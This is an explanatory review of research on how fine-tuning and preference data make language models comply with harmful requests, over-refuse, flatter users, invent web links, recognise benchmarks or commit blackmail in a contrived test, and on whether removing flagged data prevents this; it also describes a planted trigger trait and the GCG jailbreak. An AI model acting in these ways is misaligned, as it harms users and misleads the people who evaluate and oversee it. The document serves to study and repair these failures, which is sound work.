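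Single features are often too narrow for an audit. One might fire on bold text in Markdown and another on bold text in LaTeX. So the researchers grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing whether one feature fires helps predict whether the other does. They kept the strongest 1% of links between features and discarded very small groups, which left 814 clusters.

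### Testing which concepts the labels favour

With these clusters, Bhalla and colleagues search the preference data for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Their response-based search works as follows:

1. For each preference pair, count how often every feature fires in the chosen response and in the rejected one.
2. Add the two counts together and group pairs in which the same concepts appear, regardless of which response they appear in. This gave 512 data clusters with a median of 401 pairs.
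3. Score each pair on each feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response only, −1 if it does so in the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the features in the cluster.
4. Subtract the average score of all pairs outside the data cluster from the average score inside it.
5. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, discard results whose sign differs between the halves, and rank the rest by the smaller of the two effects.

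Suppose a feature cluster for refusal has ten features. In one pair, six fire only in the rejected response, one fires only in the chosen response, and three fire in both. The pair's score is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If the average score is −0.3 in a data cluster about crime fiction and 0.02 elsewhere, the difference is −0.32, and the hypothesis is that DPO will make the model refuse less when it writes crime fiction.

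Step 2 adds the two responses together to keep the test from being circular. Grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would guarantee a consistent difference in every group. With the sum, a pair that rewards refusing a violent story and a pair that rewards writing one can land in the same data cluster, and the comparison then shows which kind dominates. Subtracting the average outside the cluster removes effects found across the whole dataset, such as longer chosen responses giving nearly every feature more chances to fire.

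The search covers about 417,000 combinations of data cluster and feature cluster before any filtering, so some will look striking by chance. Checking that the effect has the same sign in both halves is a weak safeguard, because noise passes it half the time. Ranking by the smaller of the two halves' effects helps more. The researchers point out that pairs with shared topics, templates or sources aren't independent, which makes the usual statistics look stronger than they are.

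A separate search starts from features that fire in the prompt. It takes the pairs whose prompts express a given concept most strongly and compares the differences between their chosen and rejected responses with the same differences in all other pairs. This helps find overrefusal. If chosen responses across a dataset contain more refusals than rejected ones, that could be good or bad, but if it happens on requests for harmless advice, the data is probably teaching the model to refuse too much.

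### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained their Llama model with DPO on Dolci and had the checkpoints from before and after training answer Dolci prompts. For each feature cluster, they compared the change that the preference data predicted with the change in the model's answers. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters in the response-based search (R² = 0.9) and 58% in the prompt-based search. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to the rarity of the prompt clusters, which often covered only about 0.1% of the data.

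An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it applies to prompts from the training dataset, and the same SAE was used for both the prediction and the measurement. It is also an average over concepts that differ greatly in importance. The response-based search mostly found formatting, stock refusals and a typical assistant's tone, which occur throughout the data. A method could predict those well, miss most rare behaviours, and still have a high R². The R² also doesn't show which pairs caused a change, because the test removed no data.

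Goodfire has a financial interest in these results. It is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models, and it invites readers of its announcement to sign up for the platform. The announcement includes the 0.9 figure but not the 0.58, although three of its four case studies on Dolci come from the prompt-based search.

### The goblin test

The researchers also planted a known flaw. They had a language model rewrite 87,000 SFT responses so that the word "goblin" kept turning up, and replaced 13,680 preference pairs, about 5%, with pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the DPO stage with each of four repairs:

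- Filtering removes the offending examples or, as here, only the offending tokens.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for goblins to the prompt during training. The model can then learn that goblins belong in answers to such requests, and the researchers leave the request out afterwards.
- Activation steering adds the goblin direction to the activations during training. Since this already makes goblins likely, the weights need to change less to produce them.
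- Reward shaping adds an offset to the DPO loss, depending on how much more the chosen response shows the trait than the rejected one.

All four greatly reduced the goblins. Removing tokens worked less well for vaguer traits that the researchers planted in the same way, such as formality, presumably because no particular words carry the trait.

The paper demonstrates only that the pipeline could intervene on the goblins, although Goodfire announced that it could "identify and intervene on" them. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they built the goblin direction from separate examples written for the purpose. To test discovery, one team would need to plant a flaw and another would need to search for it without knowing what it was.

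### Lost safeguards

The response-based search found that many pairs in Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, often under a fictional framing. In one pair, the user describes a world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that locates a drug dealer. The chosen response complies with the request, while the rejected one is a refusal. Goodfire gives a matching example from the trained models. When a user said that a thriller needed a description of an illegally modified pistol, the model refused before DPO but tried to comply afterwards.

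Bhalla and colleagues measured harmful responses on a set of safety benchmarks in four models, and then repeated DPO with several repairs. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses, with the best setting for each repair:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
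| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Removing pairs returned the rate to its pre-DPO level or lower in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also preserved most of DPO's improvements. Average accuracy on general benchmarks was 40.4% before DPO, 43.4% after it and 42.9% with the pairs removed. The share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 88.8% to 98.8% after DPO and was 96.0% with the pairs removed.

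Reward shaping can push the harmful rate much lower because it does more than cancel a lesson. The modified loss for a pair is

$$
L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\Delta + \lambda\,(s_c - s_r)\right)
$$

where βΔ is the difference from the original DPO loss, *s_c* and *s_r* are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is negative. At the start of training Δ is zero, and the strength of a pair's pull on the model is σ(−*o*), where *o* is the offset λ(*s_c* − *s_r*). An ordinary pair has a pull of 0.5. With λ = −2, a pair whose rejected response scores one unit higher on refusal has an offset of 2 and a pull of only 0.12. A pair whose chosen response scores one unit higher has a pull of 0.88. Training therefore plays down the pairs that reward compliance and emphasizes those that reward refusal. The cost is some overrefusal: with reward shaping, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 84.4%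 of harmless requests, fewer than before DPO.

In this repair, clustering only suggested which trait to target. To choose which 5% of pairs to remove, the researchers built a refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then dropped the pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one. They report no run with a random 5% removed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. As Ai2 notes, researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, so they could have found this problem with a standard benchmark.

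### Behaviours that nobody would have tested for

The prompt-based search produced stranger results. Bhalla and colleagues examined four of them in Llama 3.1 8B, each with 100 test prompts:

- **Invented links.** When users ask for resources on a sensitive topic, such as stigma against unemployed people, the chosen responses contain authoritative-looking web links. After DPO the model produced many more links, and nearly all those the researchers checked by hand were made up.
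- **Flattery about physics.** Asked about a photon by a frustrated user, one chosen response calls the user's concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected response goes straight to a definition. After DPO, the model praised users who sent it pseudo-profound physics questions full of meaningless equations. Its scores on general sycophancy tests barely moved.
- **Fan fiction.** In a small group of pairs, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and nearby fish die of the smell. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely decline.
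- **Recognizing benchmarks.** Some prompts ask which dataset would suit a research idea. The chosen responses describe the dataset and its uses, while the rejected ones just name it. After DPO, the model was better at identifying a benchmark from a description without its name, which could make its later test results less trustworthy.

The results of the repairs were much weaker here than for the safeguards:

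| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Flagged pairs removed | Best reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | Links that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Flattery about physics | Praise, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |
| Fan fiction | Average rating for seven typical elements | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | not reported |
| Recognizing benchmarks | Correctly named | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

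DPO made all four behaviours more common, as the search had predicted. This result is the best evidence that the method can find real problems without being told which trait to look for, and Ai2 makes the same point about the fan fiction. But the effects vary in size. An average praise score of 2.18 out of 7 is mild flattery, whereas the number of dead links rose elevenfold.

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, 3.75% of the dataset, but about 85% of the increase in invented links remained. Reward shaping removed just under half of the increase in physics flattery. Removing the pond stories had no effect on the fan fiction, and removing the dataset recommendations had no effect on benchmark recognition.

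### Why removing a cluster may change nothing

A cluster is evidence that many preference pairs share something the model represents. If the chosen responses in the cluster also differ consistently from the rejected ones, that difference is evidence of what the labels reward on those prompts. It isn't evidence that the model will learn the behaviour, or that it learned the behaviour from those pairs. In the fan-fiction experiment, the flagged group was only 0.3% of the preference data. The researchers later found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data, so the model could already write them. Any other pair that rewards compliance over refusal might then have made it more likely to write them.

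Bhalla and colleagues blame the failures mainly on entanglement. Flattering people about physics overlaps with flattering people in general, so a narrow repair can't easily separate the two. They had the same difficulty stopping DPO from increasing the use of bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes. Suppressing any one of these usually suppressed the others. Interventions based on SAE features were more specific but tended to reduce the formatting less.

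The amount of data removed may also matter. The researchers restored the safeguards by removing 5% of the data, selected from the whole dataset. When they tried to prevent the pond stories, they removed only one small group found by topic, which left similar lessons elsewhere in the data. Other ways of choosing data to remove can fail too. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that several standard attribution methods did no better than random removal on most behaviours.

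It is also unclear how often the search is wrong. The researchers browsed the highest-ranked results and wrote up the most interesting ones, but they don't say how many other hypotheses they followed up or how many of those were false. An auditor would want to know both before using a training run to test each hypothesis.

The clusters may also depend on which SAE is used. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If they do, a second SAE could divide the same preference data differently and rank different hypotheses highest. An auditor could train two SAEs and start with the hypotheses that both produce.

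## Does removing the flagged data remove the behaviour?

It depends on the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri eliminated most of a harmful behaviour by removing about 8% of OLMo 2's preference pairs and repeating DPO. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), removed up to 25% of a sample of Olmo 3's SFT data. For most of the seven behaviours they studied, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Both teams ranked the data using activations, gradients and an LLM judge, so the ranking methods alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

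### Harmful requests with a word limit

If a user asks OLMo 2 7B to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refuses both before and after DPO. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refuses, but the DPO checkpoint complies in 95 of 100 attempts. The effect is stronger in the 32B model.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all of the roughly 378,000 pairs by their cosine similarity with the trait direction, the average difference between the two checkpoints' answers to 150 such requests. They then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They also tried two other rankings. One ranked pairs by an LLM judge's toxicity score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The other used LESS, a gradient-based method for finding training examples that would change the weights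 in the same way as the harmful answers.

They tested the retrained models on 120 prompts from real conversations, none of which they had used to build the direction. The table gives the best results, relative to a model retrained on the unmodified data:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more overrefusal |
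| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more overrefusal, slightly worse mathematics |
| Drop every pair with a response from one of four models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

The main text says that removing pairs didn't hurt the model's score on XSTest, the overrefusal benchmark, but the appendix reports a slight increase in overrefusal for both removal and swapping. The five highest-ranked pairs all ask for crude or sexual comedy or for mockery, and none resembles the request for a false message about a competitor. They share only that the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. Some of these requests are merely tasteless, so removing such pairs also removes some encouragement to answer harmless requests, and some increase in overrefusal is to be expected.

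Swapping the labels is a stronger intervention than removing the pairs, because a swapped pair pushes the model in the opposite direction. If the effects of pairs added up, swapping would have twice the effect of removal. It gained only 15 percentage points over removal, partly because removal had left little room for improvement. Swapping is also weaker evidence about the cause, because thousands of pairs that reward refusal would probably make a model refuse more even if the original pairs had never made it comply.

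For the last row of the table, the researchers counted how often each of the 20 models that wrote the responses appeared as the chosen side among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair that involved any of the top four. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would have removed about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the direct removal, so the larger effect isn't surprising. The result also doesn't establish which models' responses caused the behaviour. The researchers repeated the exercise with four different rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a ranking that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 differences, instead of its match with their average.

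### What the ranking cost

Scoring the whole dataset with the trait direction took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost $30. The gradient-based method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the LLM judge cost $500.

The $30 doesn't include building the direction. To find their 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri had both checkpoints answer 8,000 requests 100 times each, with and without a formatting instruction, and had an LLM score every answer. That comes to 3.2 million answers, more than four times as many as the judge read to rank the entire dataset. The gradient-based method also needed this step because it used the same 150 requests, but the judge didn't. The trait direction is therefore clearly cheaper than gradients here, but its cost advantage over the judge depends on already knowing which prompts trigger the behaviour.

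The trait direction was also not the best ranking at every removal size. At the smallest, a few thousand pairs, the judge and the gradient-based method both reduced the behaviour more.

### Seven behaviours in a small copy of Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee didn't have the compute to repeat Olmo 3's full SFT stage dozens of times, so they ran a smaller version. They fine-tuned the 7B model's mid-training checkpoint on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for the Think model, which reasons at length before answering. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. At their setting, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

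They chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the mid-trained one:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal in politics
- siding with the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, an LLM judge scored the model's answers to 100 questions. The researchers then ranked the 25,000 training examples with four kinds of method. The first was an LLM judge, and the second was EK-FAC, an approximate influence function. The third was a probe, here a trait direction fitted with logistic regression to separate responses with the behaviour from those without it. The fourth compared how SFT shifted the model's activations on a training example with how it shifted them on prompts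 that bring out the behaviour. The researchers removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and trained again.

Targeted removal had little effect on behaviours other than refusal. Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 50 of the 25,000 examples use "valid" alongside a word such as "feelings". Removing more and more data in the judge's order did reduce the habit of presenting both sides, but removing examples at random reduced it just as fast.

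Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks sharply reduced that behaviour. But the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so the training run had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant. A filter-and-retrain test that measured only the target behaviour would not have revealed this failure.

Bold type gave the most surprising result. The researchers removed every pair of asterisks, which mark bold in the training text, but the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before. A poor ranking can't explain this failure, because a text search can find the asterisks.

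### A mixture with a known answer

Perhaps the rankings were simply bad. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method had to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method of choosing | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
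| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

Most of the methods clearly work when there is a distinct body of bad data to find. The exception is EK-FAC, whose advantage over random removal is only about one standard error with 800 answers per model. EK-FAC also removed more of the risky examples than the activation-shift method but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed doesn't determine the outcome. Some bad examples seem to matter more than others, or the ordinary conversations each method removed may have mattered too.

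The control is much easier than a real audit because half the mixture was bad and a reader can recognize reckless financial advice. Kowal and colleagues found the same on their own half-flawed mixtures, where training on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. The control therefore shows that the methods can find bad data when it is plentiful and distinctive, but not that they could find 50 subtle examples among 25,000.

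### Why refusal was different

Refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce by filtering. The probe and the LLM judge worked best, and the probe was much cheaper. To confirm that the flagged examples caused refusal, Rosser and Lee started with a dataset of only coding problems. A model trained on it refused no more often than before SFT. When they added the 25% of examples that these methods had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%.

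The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both examined refusal. Xiao and Aranguri removed pairs that had taught the model to stop refusing, while Rosser and Lee removed examples that had taught it to refuse. Both teams could identify the data responsible. When Bhalla and colleagues tried removal on Dolci, it also worked far better for refusal than for invented links or fan fiction.

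In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found a related effect at a much larger scale. They ranked every example in Tülu 3's SFT data by how closely its gradient resembled those of unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. They then trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22%, a better result than filtering with an LLM judge.

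The examples Reddy and colleagues removed included failed tool calls, arithmetic problems told as stories, and plain coding tasks. So data that weakens refusal doesn't have to contain a refusal or a harmful request. An auditor who looked only at prompts about dangerous subjects would have missed much of what they removed.

### Taught and elicited traits

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that SFT elicited most of their seven behaviours rather than teaching them. Fine-tuning teaches a trait if the model lacks it beforehand and learns it from the examples. It elicits a trait if the model can already behave that way when it acts as an assistant, and fine-tuning just makes it act as an assistant more consistently. This is plausible for Olmo 3, whose mid-training data already includes Tülu 3's examples.

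If a trait is elicited, fine-tuning on unrelated data should bring it out. Rosser and Lee trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Political lean, presenting both sides and most of the other behaviours appeared anyway. Bold type and validating feelings were weaker than in the model trained on all the data, and refusal didn't increase.

The mid-trained model should also show an elicited trait when it answers properly. Without help, only 14.5% of its answers were usable, and it often went off topic. When the researchers counted only the usable answers, or began the model's reasoning with "Okay, ", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model. The gap closed completely for some traits but remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal.

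In another test, the researchers cut off answers from Ai2's official Think model just before the behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours, but not refusal or the validation of feelings. The researchers concluded that SFT had taught these two and elicited most of the rest.

Filtering should also work better if fine-tuning begins before the model has acquired the trait. To test this, the researchers started from the checkpoint before mid-training, trained it for four times as long, and tested filtering on two behaviours. Filtering reduced the behaviours somewhat more than before, especially validating feelings. Part of that improvement may be spurious, because models that showed less of a behaviour often gave worse answers overall.

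Validating feelings fits this explanation poorly. SFT seems to have taught the behaviour, and examples containing the phrase that marks it are rare, yet removing the flagged data did not remove the behaviour when training began from the mid-trained model. Apparently, a trait can be taught without any small subset of the data being responsible.

### Traits spread across the data

Every example may contribute a little to the trait. If so, no ranking can find a small responsible subset, and targeted removal should do about as little as random removal. The trait should grow with the amount of data, whichever examples are used. It should also change a great deal if a different model writes the responses, because each response carries a faint trace of the model that wrote it.

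Sycophancy in Olmo 3 fits this description. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the 7B model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. They applied Xiao and Aranguri's method, built a direction at the same layer, and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, but sycophancy hardly fell. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could randomly discard over 70% of the dataset and still see the same rise in sycophancy.

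Mere elicitation, in which any preference training would bring out the trait, can't explain this result, because reversing the preference labels nearly eliminated the trait. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%, far below its level before DPO.

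A trait can also be spread out within each sample. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that removing whole samples did not reliably prevent this, whichever method was used to select them, but removing selected tokens worked much better. If only a few tokens in each sample carry the trait, a score for the whole sample will mostly reflect the other tokens.

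Both explanations remain possible for the habits that appeared after training on code alone. The coding answers may carry faint traces of a liberal lean, or they may have turned the model into an assistant that already had one. Coding answers from a model with a different lean should produce a different lean if the trait is spread through the responses, but should make little difference if it is elicited.

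Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on other traits. After its usual SFT, Gemini 3 Flash tends to doubt that the year is really 2026, commits blackmail in a contrived test, and expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The researchers trained the pre-SFT model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, with answers from different models. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Distress fell when the researchers changed the prompts but depended little on which model wrote the answers. Traits of a single model can therefore have different kinds of cause, and a failed removal doesn't identify which kind is responsible.

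### Was the experiment too small?

The small LoRA set-up could have hidden real effects. If so, removing the flagged data would work if Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning on all the data. Their fine-tuned model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official one. They also used only 100 questions per behaviour. If half the answers show a behaviour, the standard error is five percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small reduction.

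Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same set-up detected the effect of removing refusal data. Blank and colleagues also found that removal hardly affected sycophancy, even though they trained on preference data with the settings Ai2 had used for Olmo 3. At most, some of Rosser and Lee's six other behaviours may respond to removal so weakly that only a larger experiment would detect it.

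### SFT or DPO?

There are good reasons to expect removal to work better for DPO than for SFT. DPO learns mainly from the differences between the responses in a pair, so less of the pair's other content can teach the same trait. And when some pairs favour a behaviour and others oppose it, as OLMo 2's did on harmful requests, removing the pairs that favour it shifts training against it. In SFT data, the remaining examples may not train the model against the behaviour at all.

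But the results don't divide neatly by training stage:

| Study | Stage | Behaviour | Share removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Aranguri | DPO | Complying with harmful requests that have a formatting instruction | 8% | Down 63% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | DPO | Complying with harmful requests | 5% | Back to the level before DPO, or lower |
| Bhalla and colleagues | DPO | Writing pond fan fiction | 0.3% | None |
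| Blank and colleagues | DPO | Abandoning correct answers | up to 23% | Very small |
| Rosser and Lee | SFT | Refusing harmful requests | 10% or 25% | Larger than random removal |
| Rosser and Lee | SFT | Six other behaviours | 10% or 25% | Mostly no larger than random removal |
| Reddy and colleagues | SFT | Giving in to an automated attack | 20% | Down by up to 22% |

At both training stages, removing the flagged data worked in some cases and failed in others. All the clear successes involved whether the model refused or complied with harmful requests. The training stage may still affect how well removal works, but a fair test would need to apply the same method to the same behaviour at both stages.

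### Narrow and broad behaviours

Removal may work for narrow behaviours and fail for broad ones. A narrow behaviour comes from a recognizable kind of example, as with the risky financial advice, while a broad one is something like tone or political lean. Bhalla and colleagues' results with planted traits fit this pattern, since removing tokens worked better for goblins than for formality.

Whether the remaining data would still produce the behaviour seems to matter more than how narrow the behaviour is. Telling pond stories is a very narrow behaviour, but removing the stories from the preference data had no effect, because the SFT data contained many more like them. Telling users that their feelings are valid is fairly narrow too. Coding problems made Rosser and Lee's model present both sides of an argument, but not refuse. Refusal depended on particular examples, and removing them reduced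 it.

An auditor can test this before ranking any examples by fine-tuning once on a slice of the data that has no plausible connection with the trait. If the trait appears anyway, removing a few suspicious examples is unlikely to prevent it. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining took more time and money than all the ranking methods, so one run that prevents a fruitless search could save a good deal of both.

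Another option is to remove nearly all the data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on OASST1, a public set of conversations. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 38% to 67%, and its rate of harmful outputs rose by about two percentage points. Training on only the 5% of examples that an activation score ranked safest gave the same instruction-following ability with fewer harmful outputs. This shows that the model needed very little of the data to learn to follow instructions, but it doesn't identify which examples caused the harm, and the full dataset had added little harm in the first place.

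### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Replacing the answers to flagged prompts can remove a behaviour even when deleting those prompts doesn't. The Google DeepMind researchers selected the 734 of their 10,000 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. A model trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest doubted the date, but a model trained on the reverse combination didn't. Dropping the 734 prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

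Their explanation is that neighbouring behaviour "leaks in" when the clearest examples are gone. A model trained without answers about dates has to extrapolate from Gemini's other answers, and it ends up with the same doubts. Training on a replacement answer teaches it directly how to respond. Blackmail depended less on specific data than this suggests, because nearly every subset they tried affected it. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, increased it.

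In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared removing examples with rewriting the responses in those same examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that nobody can answer, in four models with one to seven billion parameters. They used an influence function to select 2.5% of the SFT data. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions increased abstention, and rewriting them as confident answers reduced it. The same rewriting had a smaller effect on randomly chosen examples, so the influence function had selected prompts where changing the response mattered more than usual.

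They found a similar contrast for refusal, so refusal may not always be easy to filter. Luo and colleagues removed far less data than Rosser and Lee, who removed at least 10%, which may explain the weaker effect.

Replacement is therefore the better choice for repairing a model, but it is a different test of cause. Removal tests whether the trait would have been weaker without the examples, while replacement tests whether new responses to the same prompts can override what the model learns from the rest of the data. The new responses might do so even if the old ones were harmless. Replacement also needs a source of better responses. Google DeepMind took them from models without the trait, and Luo and colleagues used templates. In preference data, every pair already contains an alternative, so swapping the labels requires no new responses, but the rejected response may be worse in other ways.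 That could be why swapping 30,000 pairs slightly lowered OLMo 2's score in mathematics.

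## Which training data makes models sycophantic or too ready to refuse?

The source of sycophancy depends on the kind. Pre-trained models already tend to favor whatever answer a prompt suggests, so fine-tuning data can't be the origin of that tendency. Abandoning a correct answer because a user objects seems to emerge mainly during SFT, and preference training then strengthens or weakens this behavior, depending on which models generated the preference pairs. For overrefusal, experiments that retrained models on different safety data suggest that what the data contains matters more than how much of it there is.

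### The case against human preferences

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like flattering answers, so training on their preferences rewards flattery. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the main source for this explanation. In preference data from Anthropic, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred a response. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

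This shows that human preferences can reward sycophancy, but not that models get most of their sycophancy from them. Evidence from pre-trained models has long been mixed, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pre-trained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But a blogger who reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's pre-trained models in 2023 found little or no sycophancy.

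### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation by running their three sycophancy tests on the released checkpoints of three model families. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (abandoning correct answers) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
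| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (agreeing with opinions) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (personal advice) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

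In all nine rows, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raises the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

The 92% overstates SFT's contribution because it includes whatever the model did before SFT. On the opinion test, the pre-trained OLMo 3 already scores 77% as high as the final model. Of the 21.9 points it gained afterwards, SFT added 8.0, DPO 2.2 and the final stage of reinforcement learning 11.7. In Tülu 3, DPO accounted for over a third of the rise between the pre-trained and DPO checkpoints. On SycEval, all three SFT checkpoints score lower than their pre-trained models, so the table provides no evidence that SFT introduced the behaviour this test measures.

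SmolLM3 complicates that last point. Its developers also released a checkpoint from between pre-training and SFT, which abandoned only 24.5% of its correct answers. The rate had fallen before SFT, which then more than doubled it to 53.4%. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss both changes.

The evidence that SFT makes models sycophantic is strongest for personal advice. Yang and colleagues measured how often each model emotionally validated people who asked open-ended questions, counting only coherent answers. SFT raised the rate from 37% to 81% in SmolLM3, from 47% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 44% to 65% in Tülu 3. The rate in replies written by people was 19%. The starting figures, which come from the pre-trained models, are less reliable than the others because fewer than half of those models' answers were coherent.

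DPO also changes advice more than the averages show. In OLMo 3, it raised the ELEPHANT average by only four points. But on forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the model became more likely to validate the writer (up 13.6 points) and to avoid direct guidance (up 18.1 points), and less likely to accept the writer's premise (down 17.2 points).

### What the highest-scoring datasets contain

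To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues projected samples from each training stage onto a sycophancy direction. A score of zero represents the average training example for a given model. In SmolLM3, SFT and preference data had the same mean score, 0.025. Preference data scored higher than SFT data in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014).

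The stages differ far more in volume. Counting repeated passes over the data, SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on seven times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family also came from SFT. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

The contents of those datasets cast doubt on the inference. For OLMo 3, the top four are school mathematics problems, Python exercises, more mathematics, and FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. In a typical example from the top dataset, a farmer doubts a news report about the weight of beef cows and decides to weigh his own herd. The response explains how to calculate the average, and contains no flattery of the farmer or agreement with him.

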